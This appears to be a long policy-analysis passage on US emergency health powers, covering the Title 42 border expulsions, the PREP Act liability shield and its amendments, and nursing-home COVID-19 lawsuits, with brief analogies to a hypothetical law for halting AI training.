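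Federal law lets people on US soil ask for asylum even if they entered illegally. Section 362 does not mention asylum, and the 1893 law is older than the asylum system. Officials therefore had to decide which statute prevailed, and they gave priority to the health order.

### The case for the order

The CDC called the danger from crowding in border facilities the "touchstone" of the order. Officers often held migrants close together in common areas for hours or days. The buildings had no space for quarantine or isolation, and COVID-19 test results took three to four days. An outbreak could infect officers and other detainees, then fill small local hospitals.

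This was a reasonable concern in March 2020. The argument that the order would keep the virus out of the country was much weaker. The order lists 424 confirmed cases in Canada and more than 4,226 in the United States as of March 17, which are similar rates per person. Both counts missed many infections, but they give little reason to think that travelers from Canada were unusually likely to be infected.

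Two months later, the CDC had some evidence that the policy was working as described. Its May order (CDC, 2020) cited Homeland Security data showing that far fewer migrants were being held in border facilities. Expelling people quickly would have that effect, but the data do not show whether the government could have reduced crowding without expulsions, for example by testing asylum seekers and releasing them to relatives while their cases proceeded.

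Many public health experts thought the Title 42 order failed to protect public health and disregarded alternatives, according to *President-Elect Trump May Again Invoke Title 42 to Restrict Immigration*, from the health policy organization KFF. In March 2022, a federal appeals court with limited evidence before it found it "far from clear that the CDC's order serves any purpose", as Axios (2022) reported. Vaccines and rapid tests were widely available by then, so the order's health rationale was much weaker than in 2020.

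### Who was exempt

The March order exempted US citizens, lawful permanent residents, and their spouses and children. It also exempted members of the military and foreigners who arrived at an official crossing with valid travel documents. Officers could make individual exceptions for humanitarian and other reasons if a supervisor approved.

Some of these exemptions fit the crowding rationale. A truck driver with a visa passes through a border crossing in minutes and never enters a holding room. The CDC also left airports out of its amended order (May 2020), explaining that they did not present the same risk. Other rules restricted nonessential travel across the land borders, so tourists could not freely drive in.

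That defense became harder to sustain in November 2021, when the government reopened the land borders to vaccinated tourists while vaccinated asylum seekers could still be expelled. In the spring of 2022, officers made exceptions for many Ukrainians fleeing the Russian invasion. The exceptions were humane, but they were not based on any difference in infection risk between Ukrainians and Hondurans.

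The Trump administration expelled thousands of children who had arrived without a parent, until a federal judge blocked the practice in November 2020. The Biden administration chose not to resume it, even after an appeals court allowed it to. These children were also held in border facilities, some of which were badly overcrowded in early 2021, so an official concerned only with infection would have had little reason to exempt them. The exemption makes sense if officials were weighing health against children's safety, but section 362 gives no guidance on how to do that, and the government generally did not give families the same consideration.

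### Evidence about motive

*The New York Times* reported in May 2020 that Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, had looked into using the power in 2019, when mumps spread through immigration detention centers and flu spread through Border Patrol stations.

In March 2020 CDC specialists opposed the Title 42 order. According to CBS News' *Trump officials prepare plans to revive Title 42 policy to expel migrants*, they thought it had no basis in public health and served the president's immigration policy, but the administration pressured the agency to issue it. The Associated Press reported that Vice President Pence told Redfield, the CDC director, to go ahead with the order after the head of the agency's quarantine division refused to support it. Pence's office denied this. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's second-ranking official, later told a House subcommittee that the evidence at the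 time did not support the policy.

These accounts come largely from people who lost an internal argument, and Redfield could have sincerely disagreed with them. But the accounts agree with one another and match Miller's earlier interest in the power. Miller made that interest plainer in 2023, when he told *The New York Times* that Trump planned to bring the policy back. The Blaze's *Trump to dust off Title 42* quotes him listing flu, tuberculosis and scabies as possible grounds, or "just a general issue of mass migration being a public health threat", which would not require an outbreak.

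The Biden administration differed from its predecessor on immigration but kept the policy for more than two years, as illegal crossings reached record levels. In October 2022, six months after the CDC had found expulsions no longer necessary for public health, the administration began using them on Venezuelans under a new agreement with Mexico. A court order kept the policy in force but did not require the government to expand it. Migration control was clearly the reason for this expansion, whatever Redfield's motive had been in 2020.

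### Expulsions and repeat crossings

Customs and Border Protection recorded about 200,000 expulsions in fiscal year 2020, about 1.1 million in each of the next two years and more than 500,000 in the policy's final months. KFF puts the total at nearly three million.

That total counts every expulsion, so it is much larger than the number of people expelled. Someone expelled to Mexico faced no bar on reentry and could try again the next day. Of the people the Border Patrol caught, the share caught more than once in the same year rose from 7 percent in fiscal year 2019 to 27 percent in 2021. Part of the increase reflects a change in who was crossing. Many migrants in 2019 were families who surrendered to agents to ask for asylum and so had no reason to cross twice. But the policy also gave people a reason to keep trying, and KFF notes a rise in crossings that agents failed to intercept. The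 repeat crossings led some Homeland Security officials to object, according to CNN's *Trump administration expected to issue public health order to restrict immigration*.

Repeat crossings also undermined the health rationale for expulsions, because each crossing brought a person into contact with agents, smugglers and other migrants again. The CDC could have used the figures on repeat crossings to reconsider whether expulsion reduced contact overall, but section 362 did not require it to.

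### Why the policy was hard to end

The original order was limited to 30 days, and the CDC renewed it for another 30 in April 2020. In May, the CDC's *Amendment and Extension of Order Suspending Introduction of Certain Persons* extended it until the director decided that the danger had ceased. According to the Federal Register, a replacement order took effect on October 13, 2020. The Biden administration issued its own order in August 2021.

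Six migrant families brought the main challenge, *Huisha-Huisha v. Mayorkas*. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that the government could probably expel them and deny them asylum. But another statute forbids sending people to places where they face persecution or torture, and the court held that the health order probably did not override it. The court sent the question of whether the policy was arbitrary back to the trial judge.

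The CDC then tried to end the policy itself, and the next year went as follows:

- On April 1, 2022, the CDC issued an order terminating expulsions, according to Justice Action Center, an immigrant-rights legal group. It was due to take effect on May 23.
- On May 20 a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the termination in a lawsuit by a group of states.
- On November 15 the trial judge in *Huisha-Huisha* ruled that the expulsion policy was arbitrary and struck it down, effective in December.
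- On December 27 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to keep the policy in place while it considered whether states could join the case to defend it.
- On May 11, 2023, the policy ended along with the COVID-19 public health emergency, because the CDC had written its order to expire with that emergency.

The Louisiana judge ruled against the CDC because it had not justified skipping public comment when it ended the policy. The CDC had also skipped public comment when it imposed the policy, so the government needed months of procedure to stop expulsions that it had been able to start overnight.

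The states said that ending the policy would make them spend more on services such as health care and schools. Those costs were real, but they came from migration, not infection. Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly wrote in his dissent from the December order that the border crisis was not a COVID crisis. Once states depended on the health order as an immigration policy, they had grounds to sue to keep it after the health agency no longer wanted it.

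Courts delayed the end of the expulsions by almost a year. The expulsions finally ended under an expiration clause, after the CDC, the migrants' lawyers and a trial judge had failed to end them. The No Sail Order had the same kind of clause, but it had made no difference there.

### Section 362 in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the second Trump administration prepared to revive the border expulsions, this time citing tuberculosis, according to plans obtained by CBS News. Crossings had by then fallen below 300 a day, so crowding was a poor argument for the move. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA in Trump's first term, said he was "not sure" why the government wanted a health measure when its other border policies seemed to be working. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) lists the plan only as reported, and the CDC does not appear to have issued the order. The administration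 may not have needed it, because it was already denying migrants access to asylum under a different statute, which lets the president bar foreigners whose entry would be "detrimental". The Supreme Court has since agreed to review that policy, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up case over Trump effort to suspend asylum access*.

The CDC used section 362 on May 18, 2026, for an outbreak of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The strain, Bundibugyo virus, is often fatal and has no approved vaccine. The order bars entry to foreigners who have been in either country or neighboring South Sudan within the past 21 days, the virus's usual maximum incubation period. A ban based on recent travel is much closer to what Congress had in mind in 1893 than one based on immigration papers.

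The Ebola order nevertheless has some familiar problems. Green-card holders were exempt for four days, until the CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2026) removed their exemption without first taking public comments. US citizens remain exempt, although a citizen returning from the outbreak zone is just as likely to be infected as a noncitizen. The CDC answers that turning others away leaves more staff to monitor returning citizens. KFF's *New Ebola Quarantine Rule Bars Entry of Noncitizens, Including Green Card Holders* (2026) points out that in earlier Ebola outbreaks the CDC screened travelers at airports and did not bar noncitizens.

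Each Ebola order lasts about 30 days. CDC's *Order* (2026) lists five renewals through October 11, and IANS's *US extends health entry rule for green-card holders* (2026) reports a sixth on November 10. By then Uganda had contained its outbreak and South Sudan had not confirmed a case, but the order covered both countries because the CDC thought they remained at risk. Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026) reports that the rule on green-card holders, which was due to lapse in November, now runs to May 25, 2027. There is no good evidence that the Ebola policy is a pretext, but renewing it has become as routine as renewing the opioid emergency.

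### What allowed the change of purpose

Section 362 requires officials to find that a danger exists when they issue an order, but not to check a year later whether the order is still reducing that danger or whether a milder measure would work as well. It sets no maximum duration and requires no report to Congress. It also lets officials choose whom to keep out, so they could stop the migrants they wanted to stop while business travelers kept crossing. Because the section has no provision on how it affects other laws, the government could treat it as suspending asylum until a court ruled otherwise.

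A stricter trigger would not have prevented much. COVID-19 was a genuine emergency in March 2020, and almost any sensible definition would have covered it. Nor would requiring the CDC director's signature, since Redfield signed. These limits would probably have done more:

- Officials would have to publish current evidence at each renewal that the order reduces infections, along with their reasons for rejecting milder measures. The CDC would have struggled to do this by late 2021.
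- Any exemption would need a health reason or a separate legal basis. This would have exposed the different treatment of vaccinated tourists and vaccinated asylum seekers.
- The order would end after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless Congress voted to extend it. Members who wanted the policy for immigration reasons would then have had to vote for it openly.
- Asylum law and the ban on returning people to torture would continue to apply unless Congress expressly suspended them.
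- The agency could end an emergency order as quickly as it had issued it.

The rule on exemptions could push officials in a real emergency to stop more people than necessary just to be consistent. It would still be useful in a law on halting AI development. An official with power to stop AI training "in whole or in part" could halt a company that had angered the White House and exempt a rival training an equally dangerous system. If the law required the order to cover every system above the same risk threshold, the official would have to stop both or explain the difference to a court.

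## The PREP Act liability shield and its expansion by amendment, 2005 to 2026

The liability shield for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments comes from the PREP Act of 2005 and blocks nearly all lawsuits over the harm those products cause. HHS amended its COVID-19 declaration under the Act twelve times without a vote in Congress, and used several of the amendments to override state laws on who can give a vaccine. Unlike the Title 42 expulsions, the shield outlasted the public health emergency, and it is due to run until the end of 2029.

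### Why vaccine makers wanted protection

Ordinary liability law makes a pandemic vaccine risky to sell. A company develops it quickly and tests it on thousands of people, and then governments offer it to tens of millions of healthy people. A side effect too rare to show up in the trials can injure hundreds of them. Others will fall ill by coincidence soon after a shot, and some of them will sue. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the manufacturers of a swine flu vaccine, and vaccination began only after Congress made the federal government the defendant in place of the manufacturers.

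Fear of an avian flu pandemic revived the problem in 2005. Congress enacted the PREP Act on December 30 as one division of a defense spending law. Republican leaders had added it late in the negotiations between the House and the Senate, so neither chamber voted on it separately. The 1976 law had given injured people a different defendant. The PREP Act went further by abolishing most of their claims and leaving them to apply to a federal compensation program that covers only serious injuries and deaths.

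### What the Secretary declares

The immunity provisions are in *§ 247d–6d* of the U.S. Code. The Secretary must first determine that a disease or other health threat is a public health emergency, or that there is a "credible risk" of its becoming one. The Secretary then publishes a declaration that recommends making or using certain products and puts the immunity into effect. For each product, the declaration must identify the disease, population, geographic area and period covered, and any limits on how people obtain the product. The act sets no maximum period and lets the Secretary choose different periods for different kinds of covered person.

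Because this finding does not depend on section 319, the immunity can continue after a public health emergency ends.

The act requires the Secretary to consider one factor, the "desirability of encouraging" the development and use of the product. It doesn't direct the Secretary to consider whether companies would make the product without immunity, or what injured patients would lose. Within 30 days of each declaration or amendment, the Secretary must send an explanation to committees of Congress. Judges ruled against both the cruise ship rules and the border expulsions, but no federal or state court can review the Secretary's decision under the PREP Act.

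An amendment also cannot take away immunity for products that people have already used. A Secretary acting alone can therefore widen the shield for any length of time, but a successor who disagrees can narrow it only for future uses.

### Which lawsuits the act bars

Chief Justice Newby (2025) set out the four elements of PREP Act immunity for the North Carolina Supreme Court in *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education*. The act defines all four broadly.

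- The defendant must be a covered person. Covered persons include the United States, manufacturers and their suppliers, distributors (among them airlines and retail pharmacies), and the professionals who prescribe or give the product. They also include "program planners", such as a state agency or an employer that runs a vaccination site.
- The product must be a covered countermeasure. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* lists four types: pandemic products, "security countermeasures" such as drugs against biological weapons, anything with an emergency use authorization, and certain respirators, which Congress added in March 2020. Pandemic products need FDA approval, an emergency use authorization or permission for experimental use.
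- The plaintiff must have a "claim for loss". Loss includes death, physical or mental injury, fear of injury, and property damage, including losses from business interruption.
- The loss must have a "causal relationship" with someone's receiving or using the product. The relationship can run through its design, testing, manufacture, marketing, prescription or any of several other activities.

*Waters v. Kory* (2026) shows how far the causal link reaches. In December 2021 Pierre Kory, a telehealth doctor known for unorthodox COVID-19 treatments, prescribed the steroid prednisone to Edward Waters. High doses can contribute to ulcers, especially in older patients, and Kory did not prescribe a drug to reduce that risk. Waters died after an ulcer perforated. His estate sued for negligence and lack of informed consent, and a trial judge let those claims proceed. In August 2026 the Second Circuit,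 a federal appeals court, ordered their dismissal. It held that prescribing prednisone had a causal relationship with the death, which was enough for immunity. It also held that a defendant can appeal immediately when a judge denies immunity, so even a plaintiff with a good argument may wait longer for a trial.

Prednisone had been in use for decades, and no manufacturer needed encouragement to supply it in 2021. The estate alleged ordinary medical malpractice, and its suit would probably have gone forward if Kory had prescribed the same pills for Waters's gout. The court's reading fits the text of the act, but the result has little to do with why vaccine makers said they wanted protection.

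### The willful misconduct exception

The only exception to the immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. An injury is serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage, or requires treatment to prevent permanent damage. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted:

1. intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose,
2. knowingly without legal or factual justification, and
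3. in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

Congress specified that this standard is stricter than any form of negligence or recklessness. Even the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act allowed suits against officials for gross negligence.

Suppose a company knowingly ships a contaminated batch of vaccine because destroying it would cost too much. That looks like willful misconduct, but the company could argue that its purpose was to save money, not to do wrong. It has a second defense if federal drug law regulates the conduct, as it usually would. In that case, a patient cannot win unless the FDA or the Justice Department has brought an enforcement action and obtained a remedy such as a conviction, fine or recall.

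Doctors, pharmacists and program planners have a different defense. They cannot be held liable for willful misconduct if they followed the Secretary's directions and reported the relevant serious injury within seven days of discovering it.

The procedure is demanding too. The plaintiff can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and must attach medical records and a sworn statement from a doctor who did not treat the injured person. A panel of three judges hears the early motions. The complaint must describe each act of willful misconduct in detail, but the evidence of what a company knew is usually in its own files. The plaintiff can't demand the defendant's documents until the court has refused to dismiss the case and the defendant has lost any appeal from that refusal. At trial the plaintiff must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, not just a preponderance.

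### Twelve amendments

Secretary Azar's March 2020 declaration covered products connected with federal agreements and products used in a public health response that a federal, state, local or tribal authority had authorized. The table is based on the history in HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) and the fuller descriptions in the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025).

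| Amendment | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| First | April 10, 2020 | Respirators approved by the federal workplace safety institute |
| Second | June 4, 2020 | Products that limit harm COVID-19 "might otherwise cause", which HHS called a clarification |
| Third | August 19, 2020 | Pharmacists giving routine vaccines to children aged 3 to 18 |
| Fourth | December 3, 2020 | Telehealth across state lines; more private distribution; some decisions not to give a scarce product |
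| Fifth | February 2, 2021 | Vaccinators licensed in other states; doctors and nurses with recently lapsed licenses |
| Sixth | February 16, 2021 | Uniformed services and certain federal employees, contractors and volunteers giving COVID-19 vaccines |
| Seventh | March 11, 2021 | Dentists, veterinarians, midwives, paramedics, students and others giving COVID-19 vaccines |
| Eighth | August 4, 2021 | Pharmacy technicians and interns giving flu vaccines to adults |
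| Ninth | September 14, 2021 | Pharmacy staff giving COVID-19 treatments |
| Tenth | January 7, 2022 | Wider authority for pharmacists and interns to give flu vaccines |
| Eleventh | May 9, 2023 | Continued immunity for many products and pharmacy services through 2024 |
| Twelfth | December 6, 2024 | Extension of that immunity through 2029 |

Every amendment widened the shield or prolonged part of it, under both Republican and Democratic administrations. Groups that benefited sometimes asked for the change. *HHS Secretary Extends PREP Act for COVID-19* (2024), from the association of osteopathic medical colleges (AACOM), credits a coalition AACOM led with winning the seventh amendment, which let nearly one million students give vaccines under supervision. The American Pharmacists Association (APhA) announced that the twelfth amendment was consistent with its request. These requests were not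 improper, and the country needed vaccinators in early 2021. But patients did not know whether they would later have a claim, so they were unlikely to organize against an amendment.

HHS's *Eleventh Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2023) took effect on May 11, the day the COVID-19 public health emergency ended, and extended liability protection beyond it. Many uses of COVID-19 products outside federal agreements would otherwise have lost protection that day, unless another emergency declaration applied. Secretary Xavier Becerra based the amendment on the credible risk of a future emergency. He made the same finding in December 2024, citing continuing outbreaks and the need to develop and stockpile vaccines and treatments.

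COVID-19 will probably pose some risk of a new emergency for as long as it circulates, so a Secretary could truthfully repeat that finding to renew the declaration in 2029 and for decades afterwards. If Congress gave AI companies a compliance shield designed the same way, one official could keep extending it long after the halt order that prompted it.

### How pharmacists got federal permission to vaccinate

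States decide who can practice medicine and pharmacy. In 2020 many of them restricted the tests that pharmacists could order or the ages of the children they could vaccinate. HHS overrode these limits by combining two parts of the PREP Act:

1. A "qualified person" can be someone whom state law allows to give the product, or anyone in a category that the Secretary names in a declaration.
2. While a declaration is in effect, a state cannot enforce a rule that differs from or conflicts with the act's requirements and concerns how qualified persons give a covered product.

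In April 2020, HHS authorized pharmacists to order and give COVID-19 tests. The next month, its general counsel concluded that a state could not effectively prohibit them from doing so. The Congressional Research Service describes such opinions as nonbinding, but in December HHS incorporated them into the declaration and required readers to interpret it consistently with them.

In August 2020 HHS extended the liability shield beyond COVID-19. Childhood vaccination had fallen as families stayed away from doctors' offices, so the third amendment let pharmacists give children aged 3 to 18 the routine vaccines that the CDC's advisers recommended, even where state law did not allow it. HHS treated the outbreaks that might follow from missed vaccinations as a health threat caused by the pandemic.

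HHS set conditions for pharmacists. They needed the vaccination training their state required, or at least 20 hours of approved training if the state required none. They also had to hold a current CPR certificate, follow state reporting rules and tell parents that children still needed checkups.

The main medical objection to the August amendment came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which argued that children should get their vaccines from a doctor who could also examine them and catch other problems. Pediatricians had a financial interest in keeping those visits, but the concern was reasonable. The requirement to tell parents to book a checkup partly answered it, but did not ensure that children were examined.

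There is also a federalism objection. A notice in the Federal Register overrode the decisions of state legislatures that had weighed pharmacists' training against access to vaccines, and no court could review the Secretary's choice of whom to authorize. HHS had a decent textual argument, because the preemption clause mentions "administration by qualified persons". But the act is mainly about liability, and few members of Congress in 2005 probably thought they were creating a federal power to license vaccinators.

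HHS reported that most Americans got their COVID-19 vaccines and tests at pharmacies, and that nearly 90 percent lived within five miles of a community pharmacy. Those figures support letting pharmacists vaccinate, but they do not show how many people would have gone without a shot under state rules, since some states already let pharmacists give them.

Pharmacists' federal permission to give routine childhood vaccines generally ended in May 2023, while their permission to give COVID-19 and flu vaccines continued. In a state with strict age limits, a pharmacist could then give a five-year-old a flu shot but not a measles shot. The permission for COVID-19 vaccines also depends on the CDC's recommendations, so if the CDC stops recommending a vaccine for some group, pharmacists lose the federal permission to give it to that group even though nobody has amended the declaration.

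### Suits over vaccines

Courts have mostly applied the immunity to mistakes in giving vaccines as well as to defects in the vaccines. Newby describes three such cases, and the defendants won all of them. In New York, a nurse gave a child the H1N1 vaccine without a parent's consent. In Oklahoma, a Walgreens employee gave a COVID-19 vaccine to a customer who had come for a flu shot. In Kansas, a Walmart pharmacist wrongly told a fifteen-year-old that she did not need her mother's permission.

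*Happel* was a harder case. In August 2021 a North Carolina high school told its football players to get tested after a cluster of infections. Fourteen-year-old Tanner Smith went to a clinic at the school, which also offered vaccines. According to the complaint, he did not want a vaccine and had no signed consent form. While his stepfather waited in the parking lot, workers tried to phone his mother, Emily Happel. When she didn't answer, one worker told another to "give it to [him] anyway".

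Smith and his mother sued the school board and the medical society, which ran the clinic together. The lower courts dismissed all their claims. In March 2025 the state supreme court agreed that the PREP Act barred the claim for battery (unwanted physical contact). But it revived their claims under the state constitution, holding that the losses listed in the act are the kinds of injury that tort law covers, which do not include violations of constitutional rights. The two Democrats on the court dissented.

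The majority's distinction is debatable, since the act covers "all claims for loss" and both claims arose from the same injection. It also would not have helped the customers in the Walgreens and Walmart cases, because a state constitutional claim of this kind works only against a state actor such as a school board.

Justice Berger, in a concurrence quoted in Carolina Journal's *Split NC Supreme Court permits teen's forced COVID vaccination suit*, identified a larger gap. The willful misconduct exception does not cover an intentional wrong if the harm "falls short of death or serious physical injury", so the victim can be left without a remedy. He thought immunity should perhaps require that the defendant gave the product lawfully. That seems a sensible limit, and it would leave vaccine makers' immunity intact if it applied only to the people who give the shots.

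States have also sued under consumer protection laws. Texas sued Pfizer in 2023 and Kansas did so in 2024, both alleging that the company had exaggerated how well its COVID-19 vaccine worked. A federal judge dismissed the Texas suit in December 2024. The act's phrase "claim for loss" creates a difficulty for both sides. The act covers losses connected with marketing and promotion, which helps Pfizer, but a state seeking penalties for misleading statements is not claiming that a vaccine injured it.

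### Attempts to end the shield since 2024

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccine makers, became HHS Secretary in 2025 and inherited a declaration with almost five years left to run. *Sen. Paul Moves to End Vaccine Makers' Legal Immunity, Including Covid Protections*, an article in The New American, a conservative magazine opposed to the vaccines, quotes a lawyer who argued that Kennedy could remove the shield "with the stroke of a pen". He could remove it for future vaccinations but not for claims by people injured in 2021, because the act does not let an amendment apply retroactively.

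Kennedy instead ended the separate declarations that allow emergency use authorizations. The device declaration ends on December 26, 2026, and the declaration for drugs and biological products ends on June 29, 2027, according to ASHE's *HHS to end emergency authorization for COVID-19 drugs, medical devices*. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains*, noted that Kennedy had kept the liability shield. But a product that qualifies for immunity only because of its emergency authorization will generally lose that immunity for uses after the authorization ends, while vaccines with full FDA licenses will keep it.

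He has also issued a PREP Act declaration himself, in May 2026, to protect those who made or gave experimental treatments and vaccines after an outbreak of Andes virus on the cruise ship M/V Hondius. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) limits the immunity to voluntary use under an FDA-supervised experimental program, by people possibly exposed on the ship and their close contacts. It was to last until July 18, with one more month for disposing of leftover products. The COVID-19 declaration had to be broader because the whole country was at risk, but the contrast shows that the act allowed but did not require its breadth and length.

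Members of Congress have proposed going further. In 2025 Representatives Thomas Massie and Paul Gosar introduced a bill against the shield. The New American supported the bill in *Reps. Massie and Gosar Target PREP Act's Liability Shield for Pandemic Products*. In February 2026 Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced the End the Vaccine Carveout Act. According to Paul's press release, carried by Capitol Releases, the act would remove the PREP Act immunity for COVID-19 vaccines and let people injured by other vaccines sue without first going through a federal compensation system. Neither bill has become law.

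### Supply against care

The Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026) reported public health experts' warnings that the Paul and Lee bill could severely reduce vaccine production. The best evidence for that fear is still the 1976 swine flu program, when a lack of insurance delayed a vaccine. The evidence from COVID-19 is weaker. Companies developed vaccines in under a year with immunity in place, but the government was also paying for research and buying doses in advance, and no part of the country went without the shield for comparison. European governments got vaccines by agreeing to cover manufacturers' legal costs, and injured people could still sue. So manufacturers probably need protection from unpredictable claims in a pandemic, but that protection may not require taking away patients' right to sue.

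The argument against the shield is that people take less care when nobody can sue them. Trial's *Restoring Remedies for Serious Vaccine Injuries* (2026), published by an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, points out that the shield would cover a vaccination given negligently in December 2029. In the Walgreens and Walmart cases, avoidable mistakes had no legal consequence for the companies. These cases do not show that immunity caused the mistakes, because pharmacists also make errors when patients can sue, and nobody appears to have measured whether errors became more common under the declaration. Professional pride and the risk of losing a job still give pharmacists reasons to be careful.

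On balance, the case for immunity is much stronger for a company making a new vaccine in 2020 than for a pharmacy giving a familiar one in 2026. The manufacturer can't know in advance about a one-in-a-million side effect, but a pharmacist can check which vaccine is in the syringe, and ordinary insurance covers giving the wrong one. The act would have let Becerra set a shorter immunity period for pharmacies than for manufacturers. But HHS also overrode state licensing limits by naming pharmacists as qualified persons, and the act has no obvious way to give them permission to vaccinate without the immunity. Congress could separate the two powers, so that a Secretary could authorize more vaccinators without also shielding them from negligence claims.

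## Lawsuits over COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes, 2020 to 2026

Nursing homes tried to use the PREP Act against lawsuits that had little to do with vaccines or drugs. By the time the federal emergency ended in May 2023, more than 160,000 residents had died of COVID-19, according to federal data that omit many deaths from before May 2020. Families who sued mostly alleged negligence. The homes argued that the PREP Act barred the claims and that federal courts should hear them. Federal appeals courts ruled that the cases did not belong in federal court, but some took until 2024 or 2025. State appeals courts have only recently begun to rule on whether the Act bars the claims.

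### What families alleged

The complaints made similar allegations. In the Third Circuit's *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* (2021), the estates of four residents of two New Jersey homes alleged that the homes had failed to provide protective equipment, had diagnosed the disease too late, and had let in visitors and employees without masks or temperature checks. In the Seventh Circuit's *Martin v. Petersen Health Operations* (2022), a daughter alleged that her mother's nursing home in Illinois had too few nurses, let nurses work while sick, and did not isolate residents with symptoms. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported allegations that nurses at The Heights of Summerlin, a facility in Nevada, cared for more than 30 patients at once.

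### Why homes wanted the PREP Act and federal court

Masks and tests can be covered countermeasures under the act, and nursing homes argued that running an infection-control program made them "program planners", one of the groups it protects. If they were right, they would be immune from claims of negligence and even gross negligence. Reagan (2026), a lawyer for nursing homes, writes in *Legally Speaking* that this mattered most in states that had not passed their own immunity laws.

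According to Reagan, the homes planned to move the cases to federal court and then ask for dismissal. A defendant can "remove" a case from state court if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court, and a federal judge who lacks jurisdiction "remands" it, or sends it back. DRI, an association of defense lawyers, warned in its *Cagle v. NHC* brief that leaving immunity to state judges would produce inconsistent rulings. The concern was fair, because a nursing home in one state could be immune for conduct that led to a trial in another.

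The homes stood to gain dismissals as well as uniformity from moving the suits to federal court. Their main argument for removal was complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which a federal law takes over an area so fully that a state-law claim counts as a federal one. The PREP Act creates no federal negligence claim, so a judge who accepted this argument would usually have had to dismiss the suit.

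Under the homes' reading, failing to use a product was close enough to using it to bar a lawsuit, so the family could have applied only to the federal compensation program. That program covers injuries "directly caused" by a countermeasure, a test that a family complaining that nobody had worn a mask could hardly meet.

### Whether failing to use a product "relates to" its use

The act gives immunity for losses "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" the administration or use of a covered countermeasure, and the nursing homes relied on the phrase "relating to".

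Their reading works best when a product is scarce. If a clinic has one dose of vaccine and gives it to the frailer of two patients, the other patient goes without because of that use. A home that gave its last masks to the nurses treating infected residents could likewise argue that its other staff went without because of that use.

The Fifth Circuit accepted that rationing might qualify, but not that a failure to take precautions did. Its opinion in *Manyweather v. Woodlawn Manor*, reprinted on FindLaw, relied on the act's requirement of a "causal relationship" between the loss and a product's administration or use, which is missing when a resident dies because a home took no precautions. The Seventh Circuit called an allegation that a home failed to use masks "the opposite" of a claim that a countermeasure caused harm.

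These courts have the better reading of the law where a home did nothing. It is harder to classify a home that bought too few masks, handed them out late or trained its staff badly, because it did use masks to some extent. Even then, the family usually attributes the death to the hours when nobody was wearing one.

### The department's advisory opinions

HHS's general counsel issued the first broad advisory opinion on PREP Act immunity for COVID-19 in April 2020, after suppliers and others asked about its scope, according to Mondaq's *HHS Issues Advisory Opinion Regarding PREP Act Tort Liability Immunity*. The fourth amendment to the declaration addressed scarce products that December, but judges in a growing number of nursing home suits still asked whether the act applied at all when a product was not used.

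In HHS's *Advisory Opinion 21-01 on the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2021), issued on January 8, general counsel Robert Charrow argued that a "conscious decision" not to use a countermeasure could relate to its use, and so could be covered by the act's immunity. A nursing home that had never bought protective equipment or made any decision about it might not be immune. He also asserted that the act completely preempts state law.

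Charrow's distinction between decisions and neglect makes sense for rationing, but he did not limit it to scarce products. A manager who considered masks and rejected them as too expensive might therefore have had a better defense than one who never thought about them. Charrow also expected plaintiffs to get better at alleging that a home had made no decision, and he suggested that federal judges could look into the facts behind such complaints.

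The opinion was nonbinding, like the earlier ones, but HHS repeated the claim of complete preemption in the declaration's fifth amendment in February 2021. A federal judge in California kept a nursing home case in federal court that month. Nearly every other federal trial judge who considered the question sent the case back to state court.

Appeals courts gave HHS's view almost no weight. The Third Circuit held that Congress had not authorized HHS to decide which cases federal courts can hear, and found no real legal reasoning in the amendments. The Seventh Circuit called the general counsel's reasoning "thin" and noted that the government had not filed a brief in any court expanding on it. The nursing home in that case cited the clause that bars courts from reviewing the Secretary's actions, but the judges said it had not explained how the general counsel was "the Secretary", or why interpreting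 the act in a private lawsuit amounted to reviewing his opinion.

### *Maglioli* step by step

The New Jersey defendants filed for removal on May 29, 2020, and a federal trial judge rejected the attempt on August 12, according to Troutman Pepper's *Federal Court Ruling Casts Doubt on Nursing Homes’ Ability*. The Third Circuit affirmed in October 2021, in what was apparently the first federal appeals ruling on the question. It worked through the homes' arguments as follows:

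1. **Federal officers.** A private party can remove a case if it was "acting under" a federal officer. The homes cited instructions from federal health agencies, but the judges read these as guidance. Even close regulation would not have been enough, because the party must help the government carry out its own work, as a contractor does. The homes' status as critical infrastructure did not help either, since clergy and dry cleaners had it too.
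2. **Complete preemption.** The judges asked whether the act creates an exclusive federal claim and, if so, whether the estates could have brought it. The act does create one, for willful misconduct, but the estates alleged negligence. Their request for punitive damages used the word "willful" without alleging that the homes had meant to achieve a wrongful purpose.
3. **The compensation fund.** The homes argued that the fund also displaced state claims. The judges answered that applying to a fund is not a lawsuit, and that no appeals court had found complete preemption on that basis. They contrasted the PREP Act with a law passed after the September 11 attacks, which created an exclusive federal claim for damages in general.
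4. **A federal question inside a state claim.** Some state-law claims belong in federal court because they necessarily depend on a federal issue. PREP Act immunity is a defense, and the estates could state their whole case without mentioning it.

The decision did not settle whether the homes were immune, and they could still raise the PREP Act as a defense in state court. The judges also left open whether a defendant could remove a suit to federal court if it did allege willful misconduct as the act defines it.

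### Other appeals courts

The Fifth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits ruled against removal to federal court in 2022. By June of that year, the parties in *Martin* had counted more than 80 other suits that defendants had removed and judges had sent back to state court.

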